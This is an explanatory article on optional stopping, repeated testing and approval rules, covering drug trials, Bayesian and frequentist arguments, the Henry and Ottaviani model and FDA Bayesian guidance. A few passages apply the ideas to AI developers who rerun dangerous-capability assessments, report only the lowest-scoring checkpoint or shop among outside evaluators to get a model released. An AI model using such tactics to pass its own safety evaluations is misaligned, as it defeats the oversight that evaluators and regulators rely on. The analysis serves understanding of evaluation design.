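# Optional stopping and repeated testing by applicants seeking approval

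## What an applicant controls when it runs its own tests

Many products need approval before they can go on sale, and the firm seeking approval often produces the evidence for it. A pharmaceutical company, for example, pays for the clinical trials on which a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), bases its decision. The company is the applicant, which seeks approval and runs or pays for the tests, and the regulator is the approver. An applicant that runs its own tests can nearly always use *optional stopping*, which means choosing when to end the tests based on the results so far. It can often also test again after a bad result, leave results out of the file, or apply somewhere else. Statisticians have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether the reason for stopping changes what the results mean. Economists have since asked what rule the approver should adopt,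 given that the applicant will respond to it.

An AI developer can be in much the same position as the drug company. Suppose it may release a new model only if the model scores low enough on a capability assessment, which tests whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. The developer runs the assessment itself, though for the developer the favourable result is a low score.

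The applicant and the approver want different things. In the simple model of Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, the applicant pays for the research and gets a fixed benefit from approval, whether the product is good or bad. The approver gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one and gets nothing from a refusal. The applicant therefore values information only for the chance of persuading the approver with it. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, adds that a drug company may have learned things in its own development work that the FDA does not know, and that the FDA cannot make a company continue a trial it wants to end.

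The law partly determines how much an applicant controls. Henry and Ottaviani recount that in the early days of American drug regulation, companies could essentially take a drug to market whenever they liked. After about 106 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent, Congress passed an act in 1938 that required companies to submit safety data first, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. The 1962 amendments, which followed the thalidomide disaster, led towards the modern FDA, which can announce its standard of evidence before the research starts. *Commitment* is the ability to announce a rule in advance and keep to it even when one would later prefer not to. What the approver should do depends a good deal on whether it has this ability.

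### One test and 100 products

If an approver faces 100 products that look the same from the outside, 30 of them good and 70 bad, each has a 30% probability of being good before any test. This probability is the *prior*. Expressed as *odds*, it is 30 to 70, or about 0.43 to 1.

A good product passes the test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. A pass is therefore four times as probable from a good product as from a bad one, and that number, 4, is the *likelihood ratio* of a pass. The likelihood ratio of a fail is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The probability after the evidence, the *posterior*, follows from Bayes' rule, which in odds is a single multiplication:

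posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

After a pass, the odds are 30/70 × 4 = 12/7, a probability of 12/19, or 63%. After a fail, they are 30/70 × 1/4 = 3/28, a probability of just under 10%.

The approver gains 2 from approving a good product, loses 3 from approving a bad one, and gets 0 from refusing. If *p* is the posterior probability that the product is good, approving is at least as good as refusing when 2*p* ≥ 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is at least 60%. With a prior of 30%, reaching that posterior requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 3.5, the *approval threshold*. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 4, which is just above the threshold.

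With exactly one test per product, 24 of the 30 good products and 14 of the 70 bad ones pass. The approver approves these 38 products, 63% of which are good, and gains 24 × 2 − 14 × 3 = 6. Without a test, its best choice would be to refuse every product and gain nothing, so the test is worth 6 to it. Approving two more bad products would reduce this gain to zero.

The *false approval rate* (also called the Type I error rate or the false positive rate) is the probability that a bad product gets approval, here 14 out of 70, or 20%. The *p-value* of a result is the probability of a result at least as favourable if the product is bad, so a single pass has a p-value of 0.2. The share of bad products among the approvals is 14 out of 38, or 37%, though the p-value is easily misread as a 20% chance that an approved product is bad. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review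 of statistical practice, warn against this misreading and stress that an ordinary p-value keeps its meaning only if the study kept to its plan.

The plan in this example was to run one test and stop. This is a *stopping rule*, the rule an applicant uses to decide when to end testing. Another example is "test until the first pass, but at most three times." An applicant may have a stopping rule without having written it down or thought of it as a rule.

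### Four moves

An applicant whose product has failed a test can keep testing until it gets a favourable result. Adding another test because of the results so far is called *optional continuation*. For example, a drug company might recruit more patients into a trial whose result narrowly missed the threshold, or an AI developer might rerun an assessment on the same model in the hope of a lower score. If the approver sees every result, a product with one fail needs two passes to get back to 63%, since 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4.

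An applicant can stop testing once its product passes. It already has approval, and a second test could only hurt it, because a bad product would fail with probability 0.8 and a fail would lower the posterior back to 30%. The drug company ends its trial at an early analysis that looks good. The AI developer, whose model passes by scoring low on a short assessment, has no reason of its own to test the model again with more time or better tools.

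An applicant can also start a new test after each failure and report only the pass. A bad product passes at least one of two tests with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and at least one of three with probability 0.49. An approver that sees one pass and believes it was the only test will still compute a posterior of 63%, which will be wrong. Whether the applicant can do this depends on the disclosure rules. *Whose Bias?* (2021) models police investigators who must disclose all the evidence they find, and contrasts them with the private experimenter in Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), who pays for one experiment after another and need not disclose any of the results. A drug company with an unpublished failed trial is in the private experimenter's position, as is an AI developer that assesses several checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and submits only the lowest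 score.

Finally, the applicant can take the case to another approver, a practice called *certifier shopping*. If two approvers each ask for one fresh test, and neither learns the other's result, a bad product gets past at least one of them with probability 0.36 again. This can happen even when each approver has a complete and honest file of the test it asked for. The drug company can try another country's regulator, and the AI developer can try another outside evaluator if the rules allow it.

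The approver still has a full record if an applicant extends its testing or stops early, but not if the applicant drops failures or shops among certifiers. No calculation on the visible results alone can make up for the missing results.

### Repeated looks at the same data

Stopping a test early is not wrong in itself. In the interview *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (Armitage, 2013), the British statistician who brought methods for early stopping into medicine recalls his wartime work on munitions inspection. Inspectors would test a small sample from a batch of fuses, pass or fail the batch if the result was clear, and draw more fuses only if it was not. In a clinical trial, the reasons for stopping early are ethical as well as economic, because each further patient may get the worse treatment.

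The usual error formulas hold only for a single analysis. Medical researchers conventionally call a difference between two treatments significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so a comparison of two equally effective treatments has a 5% chance of producing a false positive. An investigator who tests the data after every batch of patients, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has several chances to get a false positive, which raises the overall probability above 5%.

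*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how fast the chance of a false positive grows with repeated testing, and shows that the increase is noticeable after very few tests. The middle column below gives figures from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data. The right-hand column gives the chance of at least one false positive if the investigator discards the old data and starts afresh for each test, which is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n tests.

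| Number of tests at the 5% level | False positives, looking again at accumulating data (Pocock) | False positives, fresh data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

The middle column rises more slowly because successive looks share most of their data. Nine tenths of the data at the tenth look were already there at the ninth. Starting again and dropping the failures is much more likely to produce a false positive. But repeatedly testing the same data as they accumulate still nearly quadruples the false positive rate in ten looks, and the rate approaches 100% if the looks continue without limit.

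Other calculations agree with these figures. In 1974 McPherson published a two-page note for doctors that put the error at nearly 20% for ten looks, as *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts. Patra and Jha got 37.6% for 100 looks in a simulation. Pocock's figures count a significant difference in either direction, but a company wants only the one that favours its own product. About half of the false positives do, so ten looks raise the company's chance of getting one from 2.5% to roughly 10%, which is the same proportional increase.

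Repeated looks at the data also make a real effect easier to detect, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out, so they have benefits as well as drawbacks for an approver that cares about good products.

Pocock used the records of a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma to show what five looks at the data would have shown. At the third look, tumours had responded in 18 of 40 patients on one combination and 17 of 36 on the other, almost the same rate. At the fifth, they had responded in 23 of 67 and 31 of 59, and the p-value was below 0.05. Pocock did not call the difference significant, because an investigator who plans five looks needs a stricter significance threshold at each one. Few investigators at the time planned their repeated looks this way. In a survey that Pocock reports, results had been analysed during the trial in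 33 of 40 cancer trials, and of the 38 trials for which a question about stopping rules was answered, 22 had none.

### Why statisticians disagreed

Armitage wanted trials to follow plans that keep the error rate down however the data come in, and published a book on them, *Sequential Medical Trials*, in 1960. Anscombe (1963) rejected this approach in a long review with the same title. He argued that data should be interpreted by how probable the observed results are under each hypothesis, and that error rates are the wrong tool because results that might have occurred but did not are irrelevant. He called sequential analysis "a hoax" and thought an experimenter should feel "entirely uninhibited" about changing the stopping rule halfway through.

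In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, Armitage called it "quite clear" that likelihood ratios, and therefore posteriors, do not depend on the stopping rule. He said that Savage, Cox and Lindley saw this as a point in favour of Bayesian methods, which work with priors and posteriors, but he saw it as a point against those methods.

In the running example, both could be right about the numbers. Suppose each applicant can run up to three tests, discloses all of them, and stops as soon as passes outnumber fails. A bad product now gets approval either by passing at once (0.2) or by a fail followed by two passes (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032), so the false approval rate rises from 20% to 23.2%. The posterior for an approved product is still exactly 63%, because approvals of good products rise in the same proportion. Someone judging the product in hand will look at the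 posterior, while someone who wants to know how often bad products get through will look at the false approval rate.

That quarrel was about how a scientist should read data. An applicant complicates it, because the applicant picks the stopping rule, knows what the approver is looking for, and can decide not to start testing at all. There are five main views of what the approver should do about this:

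1. The stopping rule does not change what the evidence says, so an approver that sees all the results should work out the posterior and act on it, as Anscombe's argument implies.
2. The approver should plan for when the applicant will stop, and set its standard knowing, as Henry and Ottaviani argue, that an applicant gives up once more research is no longer worth the cost.
3. Approval thresholds should change as testing goes on, and in McClellan's model the approver does best to lower its threshold when the results are so poor that the applicant would otherwise quit.
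4. A fixed error rate keeps weak applicants away if the approver commits to it and sets it, as Tetenov (2016) proposes in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, at the cost of the trial divided by the applicant's benefit from approval.
5. The evidence should hold whenever the applicant stops, which for Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, means that an applicant with a bad product cannot expect to profit under any stopping rule.

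## The view that the stopping rule does not change what the evidence says

If Anscombe was right about stopping rules, an approver that sees every result can simply approve any product whose posterior is at least 60%. It does not need to know whether the applicant planned one test or twenty, and it has no reason to stop the applicant from looking at the results as they come in.

### Why the stopping rule drops out

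Suppose a product fails its first test and then passes two. A good product produces this sequence with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a bad one with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The ratio is the same whether the applicant planned three tests or planned to stop as soon as passes outnumbered fails, because either plan ends the testing after these three results, whether the product is good or bad.

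If the approver learns only the totals, two passes and one fail, the plan changes both probabilities but not their ratio. The results could have come in three different orders with three planned tests, but in only one with the stopping rule, because an applicant whose product passed the first test would have stopped there. The number of orders multiplies both probabilities, so for the planned tests they are 0.384 and 0.096, and the ratio is still 4.

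This view is an instance of the *likelihood principle*, according to which the evidence about a hypothesis depends only on how probable the hypothesis made the results that actually occurred. P-values violate the principle, because the same three results have different p-values depending on when the applicant planned to stop. If the applicant planned three tests, the p-value is 10.4%, which is the chance that a bad product gets a result at least this favourable (a likelihood ratio of 4 or more). If the applicant planned to stop once passes outnumbered fails, or after three tests at most, the p-value is 23.2%.

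In a 1963 passage reproduced in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded that data have the same meaning whether an investigator planned the number of observations from the start or kept collecting until a criterion was met, even one that was sure to be met eventually.

When Savage heard this principle from the statistician George Barnard in 1952, he at first thought it a scandal that anyone in the profession could hold it, as he recalled in the discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Barnard argued that the design of a sequential experiment comes down to what the experimenter intended, which people judging the experiment cannot observe. Savage said he was never comfortable with that argument, but it has some practical force for an approver. An applicant can always claim afterwards that it meant to stop where it did, and an approver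 that relies on the posterior does not have to find out whether this is true.

The stopping rule is irrelevant only if the applicant decides when to stop on the basis of results that the approver also sees. If a drug company ends a trial because of an undisclosed bad result in its own laboratory, the ending is evidence against the drug, and the posterior should fall.

### Why the posterior averages back to the prior

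One worry is that an applicant allowed to keep trying will eventually get the posterior it wants. *Who is allowed to cheat* includes the objection that a hypothesis has not faced a stringent test if the researcher can try again until the data favour it. The Bayesian answer follows from simple arithmetic.

After one test in the running example, 38 of the 100 products have a posterior of 12/19 and the other 62 have a posterior of 3/31. The average is

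0.38 × 12/19 + 0.62 × 3/31 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

which is the prior. The two terms are the good products that passed and the good products that failed. For any test, the probability of a result multiplied by the posterior after that result is the probability that the product is good *and* gives that result. Adding this up over all possible results counts each good product exactly once, so the average posterior must equal the prior.

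If an applicant whose product has failed once stops testing, the posterior stays at 3/31. If it tests again, the product passes with probability 8/31, which raises the posterior back to 30%, and fails with probability 23/31, which lowers it to 3/115. The average of these is again 3/31. The applicant's choice of whether to continue therefore doesn't change the average, and the same is true after every later test. A quantity that behaves like this is called a *martingale*. Because the posterior always lies between 0 and 1, the average remains 30% even if the applicant can go on testing without limit.

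This puts a ceiling on approvals. Let *p* be the prior, *q* the posterior that the approver requires, and *A* the share of products that reach it. Those products contribute at least *A* × *q* to the average posterior, and the rest cannot contribute less than zero. So *A* × *q* is at most *p*, and

*A* ≤ *p*/*q*

With a prior of 30% and a required posterior of 60%, the approver will approve at most half the products, however long the applicants persist and whatever stopping rules they use. Repeated significance tests set no such limit on approvals. Savage compared hoping to sample until the data justify an unjustifiable conclusion to hoping to build a perpetual-motion machine.

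### Testing without a limit

Suppose tests are free, and the applicant discloses all of them and stops only when passes exceed fails by one. The likelihood ratio at that point is always 4, because the fails cancel all but one of the passes, so the approver says yes.

Let *r* be the probability that a bad product ever gets one pass ahead. It passes the first test with probability 0.2 and is then finished. Otherwise it is one behind and has to gain a lead of one twice over, which happens with probability *r*². Therefore

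*r* = 0.2 + 0.8*r*²

The solutions are 0.25 and 1. The right one is 0.25, because a bad product tends to fall further behind as testing goes on. For a good product the equation is *r* = 0.8 + 0.2*r*², and its only solution that can be a probability is 1. So a good product is certain to succeed eventually, after fewer than two tests on average. The table shows the results for 100 products.

| Testing allowed | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Share of approvals that are good | Approver's gain |
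|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 24 | 14 | 63% | 6 |
| Up to three tests, stopping once ahead | 27.8 | 16.2 | 63% | 7.0 |
| No limit, stopping once ahead | 30 | 17.5 | 63% | 7.5 |

Removing the limit raises approvals from 38 to 47.5. Of the 9.5 extra products, 6 are good and 3.5 are bad, so 63% of them are good, the same share as before. An approver that believes each approved product has a 63% chance of being good is right in every row of the table. Without the limit, it approves 17.5 bad products instead of the 14 it would approve with one test, but approvals of good products rise in the same proportion. If the approver really gains 2 from each good product and loses 3 from each bad one, it should welcome the extra testing, because it gains 12 from the 6 additional good products and loses 10.5 from the 3.5 additional bad ones.

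The false approval rate is also limited. For a bad product, the likelihood ratio after one test averages 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1, and further tests leave that average at 1. The chance that a bad product ever reaches a likelihood ratio of 4 is therefore at most 1/4, and here it is exactly 1/4. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the chance that a bad product ever reaches a likelihood ratio of *c* is at most 1/*c* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026, *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*).

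Savage illustrated the same point with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black balls and one red. Someone wants to prove that the urn is mostly red, so they draw balls, putting each one back, until the likelihood ratio exceeds 10. This happens once red draws outnumber black draws by three. If the urn is mostly black, the probability that they never succeed is 26/27, which is above the guaranteed minimum of 9/10.

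However, the approver's gain in the table is less secure than the accuracy of its beliefs. It gains only because one pass takes the posterior to 63%, slightly above the 60% it needs. Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, point out that an applicant free to choose any design would stop exactly where the regulator is indifferent between approving and refusing. If the tests in the example gave evidence in very small amounts, applicants would stop at a posterior of 60%. The approver would then approve all 30 good products and 20 bad ones, for a gain of 30 × 2 − 20 × 3 = 0. That is the same as refusing everyone, and less than the 6 it gets from a single crude test. Its posteriors would be perfectly accurate, but it would gain nothing from the testing unless it could commit to a higher threshold.

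### When the approver is wrong about the products

This all assumes that the prior is right. Suppose the approver still believes that 30% of products are good when only 10% are, perhaps because easy approval has attracted weaker products. With one test each, 8 good products and 18 bad ones pass. With unlimited testing, 10 good and 22.5 bad ones pass. Either way, 31% of approved products are good, about half the share the approver expects.

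Optional stopping does not worsen that share, but it raises the number of approvals from 26 to 32.5 and the approver's loss from 38 to 47.5. However, an approver that sees every application has a fair chance of discovering the mistake, because it expects 38 of every 100 products to pass a single test and finds that only 26 do.

A mistake about the tests themselves is worse. Suppose the base rate really is 30%, but 10 of the 70 bad products are borderline cases that pass half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The approver, unaware of this, still treats a pass as having a likelihood ratio of 4. With one test each, it approves 24 good products and 17 bad ones, so 59% of its approvals are good. With unlimited testing, every borderline product eventually has one more pass than failures. The approver now approves 30 good products and 25 bad ones, the good share falls to 55%, and its loss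 grows from 3 to 15. Repeated testing does degrade the evidence in this case, because it most helps the borderline products, which the approver's model leaves out.

The approver might be able to spot such a product from its record. By the approver's formula, an applicant with 20 passes and 19 fails has the same likelihood ratio, 4, as an applicant with a single pass. But good products pass about 80% of the time and bad ones about 20%, so a long record near 50% fits neither. Barnard made a similar point in the discussion with Savage. He had come to think that the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but not when asking whether data fit a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. If someone set out to prove extrasensory perception by continuing until the result was significant at one in ten thousand, Barnard would look at how long it had taken. Savage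 replied that the alternatives in that case were specified well enough.

### Priors over effect sizes

A drug's effect can take any value, so a Bayesian analysis of a trial needs a prior spread over all those values. The ceiling on false approvals is therefore guaranteed only on average across the ineffective drugs that the prior allows for, not for each one.

Savage conceded this when Armitage pressed him. He said that if the true effect is very slightly negative, a determined investigator is almost sure to convince you that it is positive. He did not think this was a serious objection, because anyone with such a prior was very sure at the outset that the effect was not close to zero. David Cox, another statistician in the discussion, thought that anyone using such a prior had partly prejudged the question. An approver has particular reason to agree with Cox, because drugs that do almost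 nothing are among the most common things it has to guard against.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) proved in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* that a Bayesian cannot design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis, provided the probabilities are of the ordinary kind that can be added up over infinitely many possibilities. Such an experiment is possible with probabilities that lack this property, for example a belief spread evenly over an unlimited range. Statisticians often use flat priors of roughly this sort to express ignorance. With a flat prior and normally distributed data, the posterior probability that a drug is harmful equals the one-sided p-value, so a company that looked often enough at the data on a worthless drug could get that probability as low as it liked.

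One remedy is to give the null hypothesis of no effect a definite share of the prior probability and then compare it with the alternative. The comparison uses a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of how well the two hypotheses predicted the data, in place of the likelihood ratio. Wagenmakers and Gronau, in *Preprint: Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, show with an example that when there is no effect, the Bayes factor increasingly favours the null hypothesis as data accumulate. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the Bayes factor supports the false alternative will probably never get that result.

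But the Bayes factor still depends on how likely each effect size is under the alternative hypothesis. De Heide and Grünwald tested this by simulation in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017). They first repeated an exercise that other researchers had used to defend optional stopping. They generated thousands of experiments with no effect and thousands with an effect drawn at random from the prior, and added observations until the odds reached 10 to 1 or there were 25 observations. Among experiments with final odds of 5 to 1, about five had a real effect for each one that did not, so the odds were accurate, as the averaging argument implies.

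Then they fixed the true effect instead of drawing it from the prior. In their example, a new fertiliser raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3 metres, and the analyst uses a Cauchy distribution, a common default prior. The reported odds were somewhat inaccurate with a fixed sample of 10. The errors were much larger with optional stopping, and the odds reported for experiments that stopped early were well above the true ones. Default priors are a problem here because few people believe what they imply. For corn that normally grows to 2 metres, the same prior gives a chance of more than one in twenty that a new fertiliser will add at least 6 metres.

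Some other default priors depend on the sample size or the stopping rule, so an analyst cannot write down the prior without knowing when the experiment will stop. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only someone whose prior represents their actual beliefs, ones they would be willing to bet on, can fully ignore optional stopping.

Bayesians can reply that this is a complaint about bad priors. Savage had argued that finding one kind of prior unsuitable was no reason to adopt a method that conflicts with every prior. de Heide and Grünwald also acknowledge simulations by Schönbrodt and colleagues (2017) in which a Bayesian test with optional stopping could still be better than ordinary significance testing. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician who advises the FDA, gives a more practical reply in the slides *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*. He argues that a trial needs no adjustment for any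 number of looks at the data, and that its designers should simulate how often its conclusions would be correct if the analyst's prior differed from the reviewer's.

This seems the right test, and it means the choice of prior has to be negotiated. A scientist who chooses an unrealistic prior mostly misleads himself, but an applicant might choose one on purpose. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's worry that researchers could use priors to push a result towards the outcome they want.

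### Posterior thresholds in drug regulation

Regulators have used posteriors to decide important cases. Adusumilli and Vemulapati describe how the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine won authorisation after the posterior probability that its efficacy exceeded 30% passed a threshold of 99.5%, far stricter than the 60% in the running example. If the approver of the 100 products required 99.5%, the averaging argument would limit it to about 30 approvals, and on average fewer than one in six batches would contain a bad product, whatever the applicants' stopping rules. Adusumilli and Vemulapati note, though, that there is no clearer basis for choosing a posterior threshold than for choosing the conventional 5% significance level.

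In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. A trial would typically succeed if the posterior probability that the treatment effect exceeds some minimum is greater than a set level. For this view, the questions are how to choose that level and whether the applicant must also show a low false approval rate. The guidance allows for trials with or without that requirement.

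One option is to choose the level so that the false positive rate stays at or below a limit, typically 2.5% for a favourable result. The FDA thinks this may suit trials that use Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design, and trials whose priors contain no outside information. In an adaptive design, the company changes the trial according to the results so far, and may stop it early. So the FDA keeps a limit on the false positive rate for many of the trials in which optional stopping matters most. The company can set the criteria for its interim analyses so that the overall rate stays within the limit, so the number of looks still affects the standard.

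The other main option is to read the posterior directly. If a company and the FDA agree that the prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial, a posterior of 98% means a 2% chance that the drug does not work, and the FDA can judge whether 2% is low enough. The company may then use simulations to estimate how often a trial that finds a drug effective is right, which is 63% in the running example. The FDA also allows criteria that weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of refusing an effective one, as the approver's payoffs of 2 and 3 do.

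Neither option gives the applicant the "entirely uninhibited" freedom that Anscombe wanted. The FDA asks for the prior in advance, and for a success criterion at each interim decision. It also recommends simulations that draw the true effects from a different prior than the one in the analysis, sometimes a more pessimistic one. The case above, in which the approver assumed 30% and the truth was 10%, is a small version of this. The FDA warns that the choice of analysis prior matters more when a trial is small or has an early interim look.

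The draft also suggests using sceptical priors to deal with early stopping without changing the decision rule. In the running example, an approver that started from 20% would have a posterior of only 50% after a first pass, so the applicant could not stop there. A sceptical prior makes an early lucky result less useful to the applicant, while the approver still treats the same data the same way whatever the stopping rule.

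Supporters disagree about how much has changed. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), on Harrell's website, welcomes the FDA's first purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance. Witold (2026), in the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, was disappointed to find calibration to the false positive rate listed first, and thought the paragraph on weighing harms was too general to design a trial from. A commenter on the post called trials without false positive control "completely open", because the company and the FDA would have to agree on priors and payoffs, and the FDA would have to stay consistent as its reviewers changed. Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, likewise call choosing and calibrating success criteria the fundamental challenge of the new framework.

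## The view that the approver should plan for when the applicant will stop

When each test costs money, an applicant whose product keeps failing will eventually stop testing, and will stop sooner if the approver is stricter. Henry and Ottaviani think the approver should account for this when choosing its approval threshold.

### Wald's problem

This view starts from a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). One person pays for each observation and, after each result, decides whether to approve, reject or pay for another. The best policy sets two boundaries for the probability that the product is good. The decision-maker approves if the probability rises to the upper boundary and rejects if it falls to the lower one. In between, another observation is worth its cost.

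Suppose that in the running example approval is worth 1 to the applicant and each test costs 1/24, in the same units as the approver's gain of 2 from a good product and loss of 3 from a bad one. A planner who adds up both parties' payoffs gains 3 from approving a good product and loses 2 from approving a bad one, so the planner breaks even at a posterior of 40%, compared with 60% for the approver. The planner's best rule is to approve once passes outnumber fails by three, at a posterior of about 96%, and to give up once fails outnumber passes by two, at about 2.6%. For 100 products, this rule gives the two parties a combined gain of 67 after the cost of the tests.

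Henry and Ottaviani use this planner as their benchmark. They then divide the role of Wald's decision-maker between the applicant, who pays for the research, and the approver, who decides whether to approve.

### Evidence as a random path

In the model, a product is either good or bad, and the applicant and the approver start with the same prior. Research produces a running total of results that both can see. The total drifts upwards if the product is good and downwards at the same speed if it is bad, with random noise on top. The applicant pays a fixed amount for each unit of time spent on research. Both discount the future, so a later approval is worth less to them.

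The evidence is easiest to follow in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds that the product is good, because Bayes' rule then uses addition instead of multiplication. In the running example, each pass adds ln 4, or about 1.39, and each fail subtracts the same amount. In the continuous model, changes in the log-odds are proportional to changes in the running total, and that total is all anyone needs to know about the history.

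Let σ be the current log-odds, S the upper boundary and s the lower one. The applicant stops at whichever boundary the path reaches first. A simple formula relates the chances that good and bad products have of reaching S:

chance for a bad product = chance for a good product × e^(σ − S)

The formula holds because any path of results from σ to S raises the log-odds by S − σ, so a good product is e^(S − σ) times as likely as a bad one to produce that path. Since this ratio is the same for every such path, it is also the ratio of the total chances of reaching S. Henry and Ottaviani prove in an appendix that the formula still holds with discounting, if later approvals count for less in both chances.

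The lower boundary doesn't appear in the formula, so the approval threshold alone fixes the ratio of good to bad products among those approved. The lower boundary determines how many products of each kind are approved. The applicant controls this boundary, because nobody can force the applicant to keep paying for research.

### A lead of two passes

An approver that asks for a lead of two passes requires a likelihood ratio of 16. If testing is free, every good product eventually reaches that lead, and a bad one reaches it with probability 1/16. The approver therefore accepts all 30 good products and about 4.4 bad ones, down from 17.5 bad ones when it asked for a lead of one. Its gain rises from 7.5 to about 47, and 87% of the products it approves are good.

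A good product needs 3.3 tests on average to get two passes ahead, and 1.7 to get one ahead. The extra tests make no difference to the applicant if they are free, but suppose each test again costs 1/24. An applicant that has failed once has a 9.7% chance of having a good product. If it continues until it is two ahead or two behind, it has an 8.3% chance of approval, for an expected benefit of 0.083, and its tests cost 0.073 on average, so it is just worth continuing. If the approver asks for a lead of three, the chance of approval falls to 7.5% and the expected cost rises to 0.080, so the applicant gives up after the first fail.

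The table gives the results for 100 products, assuming that each test also delays approval, which reduces the approver's gain by 1%.

| Lead required | Applicant gives up when | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Approver's gain | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 2 behind | 28.6 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 37.2 |
| 2 passes | 2 behind | 28.2 | 4.1 | 42.8 | 20.1 |
| 3 passes | 1 behind | 22.6 | 0.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 |
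| 4 passes | 1 behind | 22.5 | 0.2 | 42.0 | 12.2 |
| 5 passes | 1 behind | 22.5 | 0.1 | 41.7 | 10.4 |

Raising the requirement from two passes to three keeps out about 3 more bad products but loses nearly 6 good ones, because their applicants now give up after an unlucky start. The approver does best by asking for two, though the margins are small, and a lead of four would do slightly better than a lead of two if delay carried no penalty. But the table shows that a higher threshold can make the approver lose good products, and a calculation based only on the visible evidence would miss this loss.

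### Who decides and who can commit

Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of organising approval, which differ in who controls the upper boundary. The applicant sets the lower boundary in all three.

Under *applicant authority*, the applicant can ask for approval only once, and the approver must answer yes or no on the evidence it has. The applicant therefore stops its research as soon as the posterior reaches 60%. If evidence arrives in small amounts, the approver again gains nothing. The applicant gets its best outcome. As research costs and discounting approach zero, its chance of approval rises to the prior divided by the required posterior, which is the maximum from the averaging argument.

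Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, had already found the same figure for a persuader who can design any experiment and commit to it in advance. Henry and Ottaviani's applicant cannot design the test and makes no such commitment, but it does just as well when research is nearly free, because at every moment it still wants to follow its original plan.

If neither side can commit, the approver can turn down a request and wait for more research. At a posterior of exactly 60%, approval is worth nothing to the approver, so it loses nothing by waiting and always does. The applicant expects this and gives up earlier. The two sides end up in the fourth row of the table, where the approver waits for a lead of four passes and the applicant gives up after one fail. Each side's choice is its best given the other's.

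The third arrangement is *approver commitment*, in which the approver fixes its threshold before research starts. An approver that can commit is more lenient than one that cannot. Setting the threshold slightly below the level it would choose at the time does the approver little harm, because small changes near the best choice have little effect. The lower threshold also leads the applicant to do more research after bad news, which definitely benefits the approver, and the approver does not pay for that research. In the example, the approver commits to a lead of two, and both sides do better than without commitment, with the approver's gain rising from 42.0 to 42.8 and the applicants' from 12.2 to 20.1.

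The approver will regret its promise whenever a product succeeds. When a product gets two passes ahead, approving it at once is worth 1.36 to the approver, but making the applicant continue to a lead of four is worth 1.64, since the applicant is now unlikely to quit. If the approver breaks its promise, later applicants will expect it to do so again and will give up after one fail. Henry and Ottaviani also find that the best promise depends on the prior, because a less promising product needs a more lenient threshold to keep its applicant interested. They keep the threshold fixed once research begins, whereas McClellan allows it to fall as bad results come in.

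### Too little research, or too much

Applicants give up too soon by Wald's benchmark under all three arrangements whenever research costs anything. The applicant pays the whole cost of continuing after bad news, but the approver gets part of the benefit. The problem is smallest under applicant authority, where approval is easiest to reach, and largest when nobody can commit.

Research after good news can be too short or too long. In the example, Wald's planner would approve at a lead of three. Research stops too early under applicant authority, at a lead of one, and too late under an approver without commitment, at four. The committed approver stops at two, which is also too early. Henry and Ottaviani show that when research costs little, a committed approver can stop too early or too late, depending on the prior.

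When research is expensive, approval comes too late even under applicant authority. The planner would save on tests by approving at posteriors close to its own break-even point, 40% in the example, but the approver has a veto and will not accept anything below 60%. Letting the approver hold out for still more evidence moves the outcome further from the planner's and makes applicants give up sooner. Henry and Ottaviani therefore conclude that, above a certain research cost, applicant authority gives a higher combined payoff than approver commitment. If the two sides discount the future heavily enough, this is true at any research cost.

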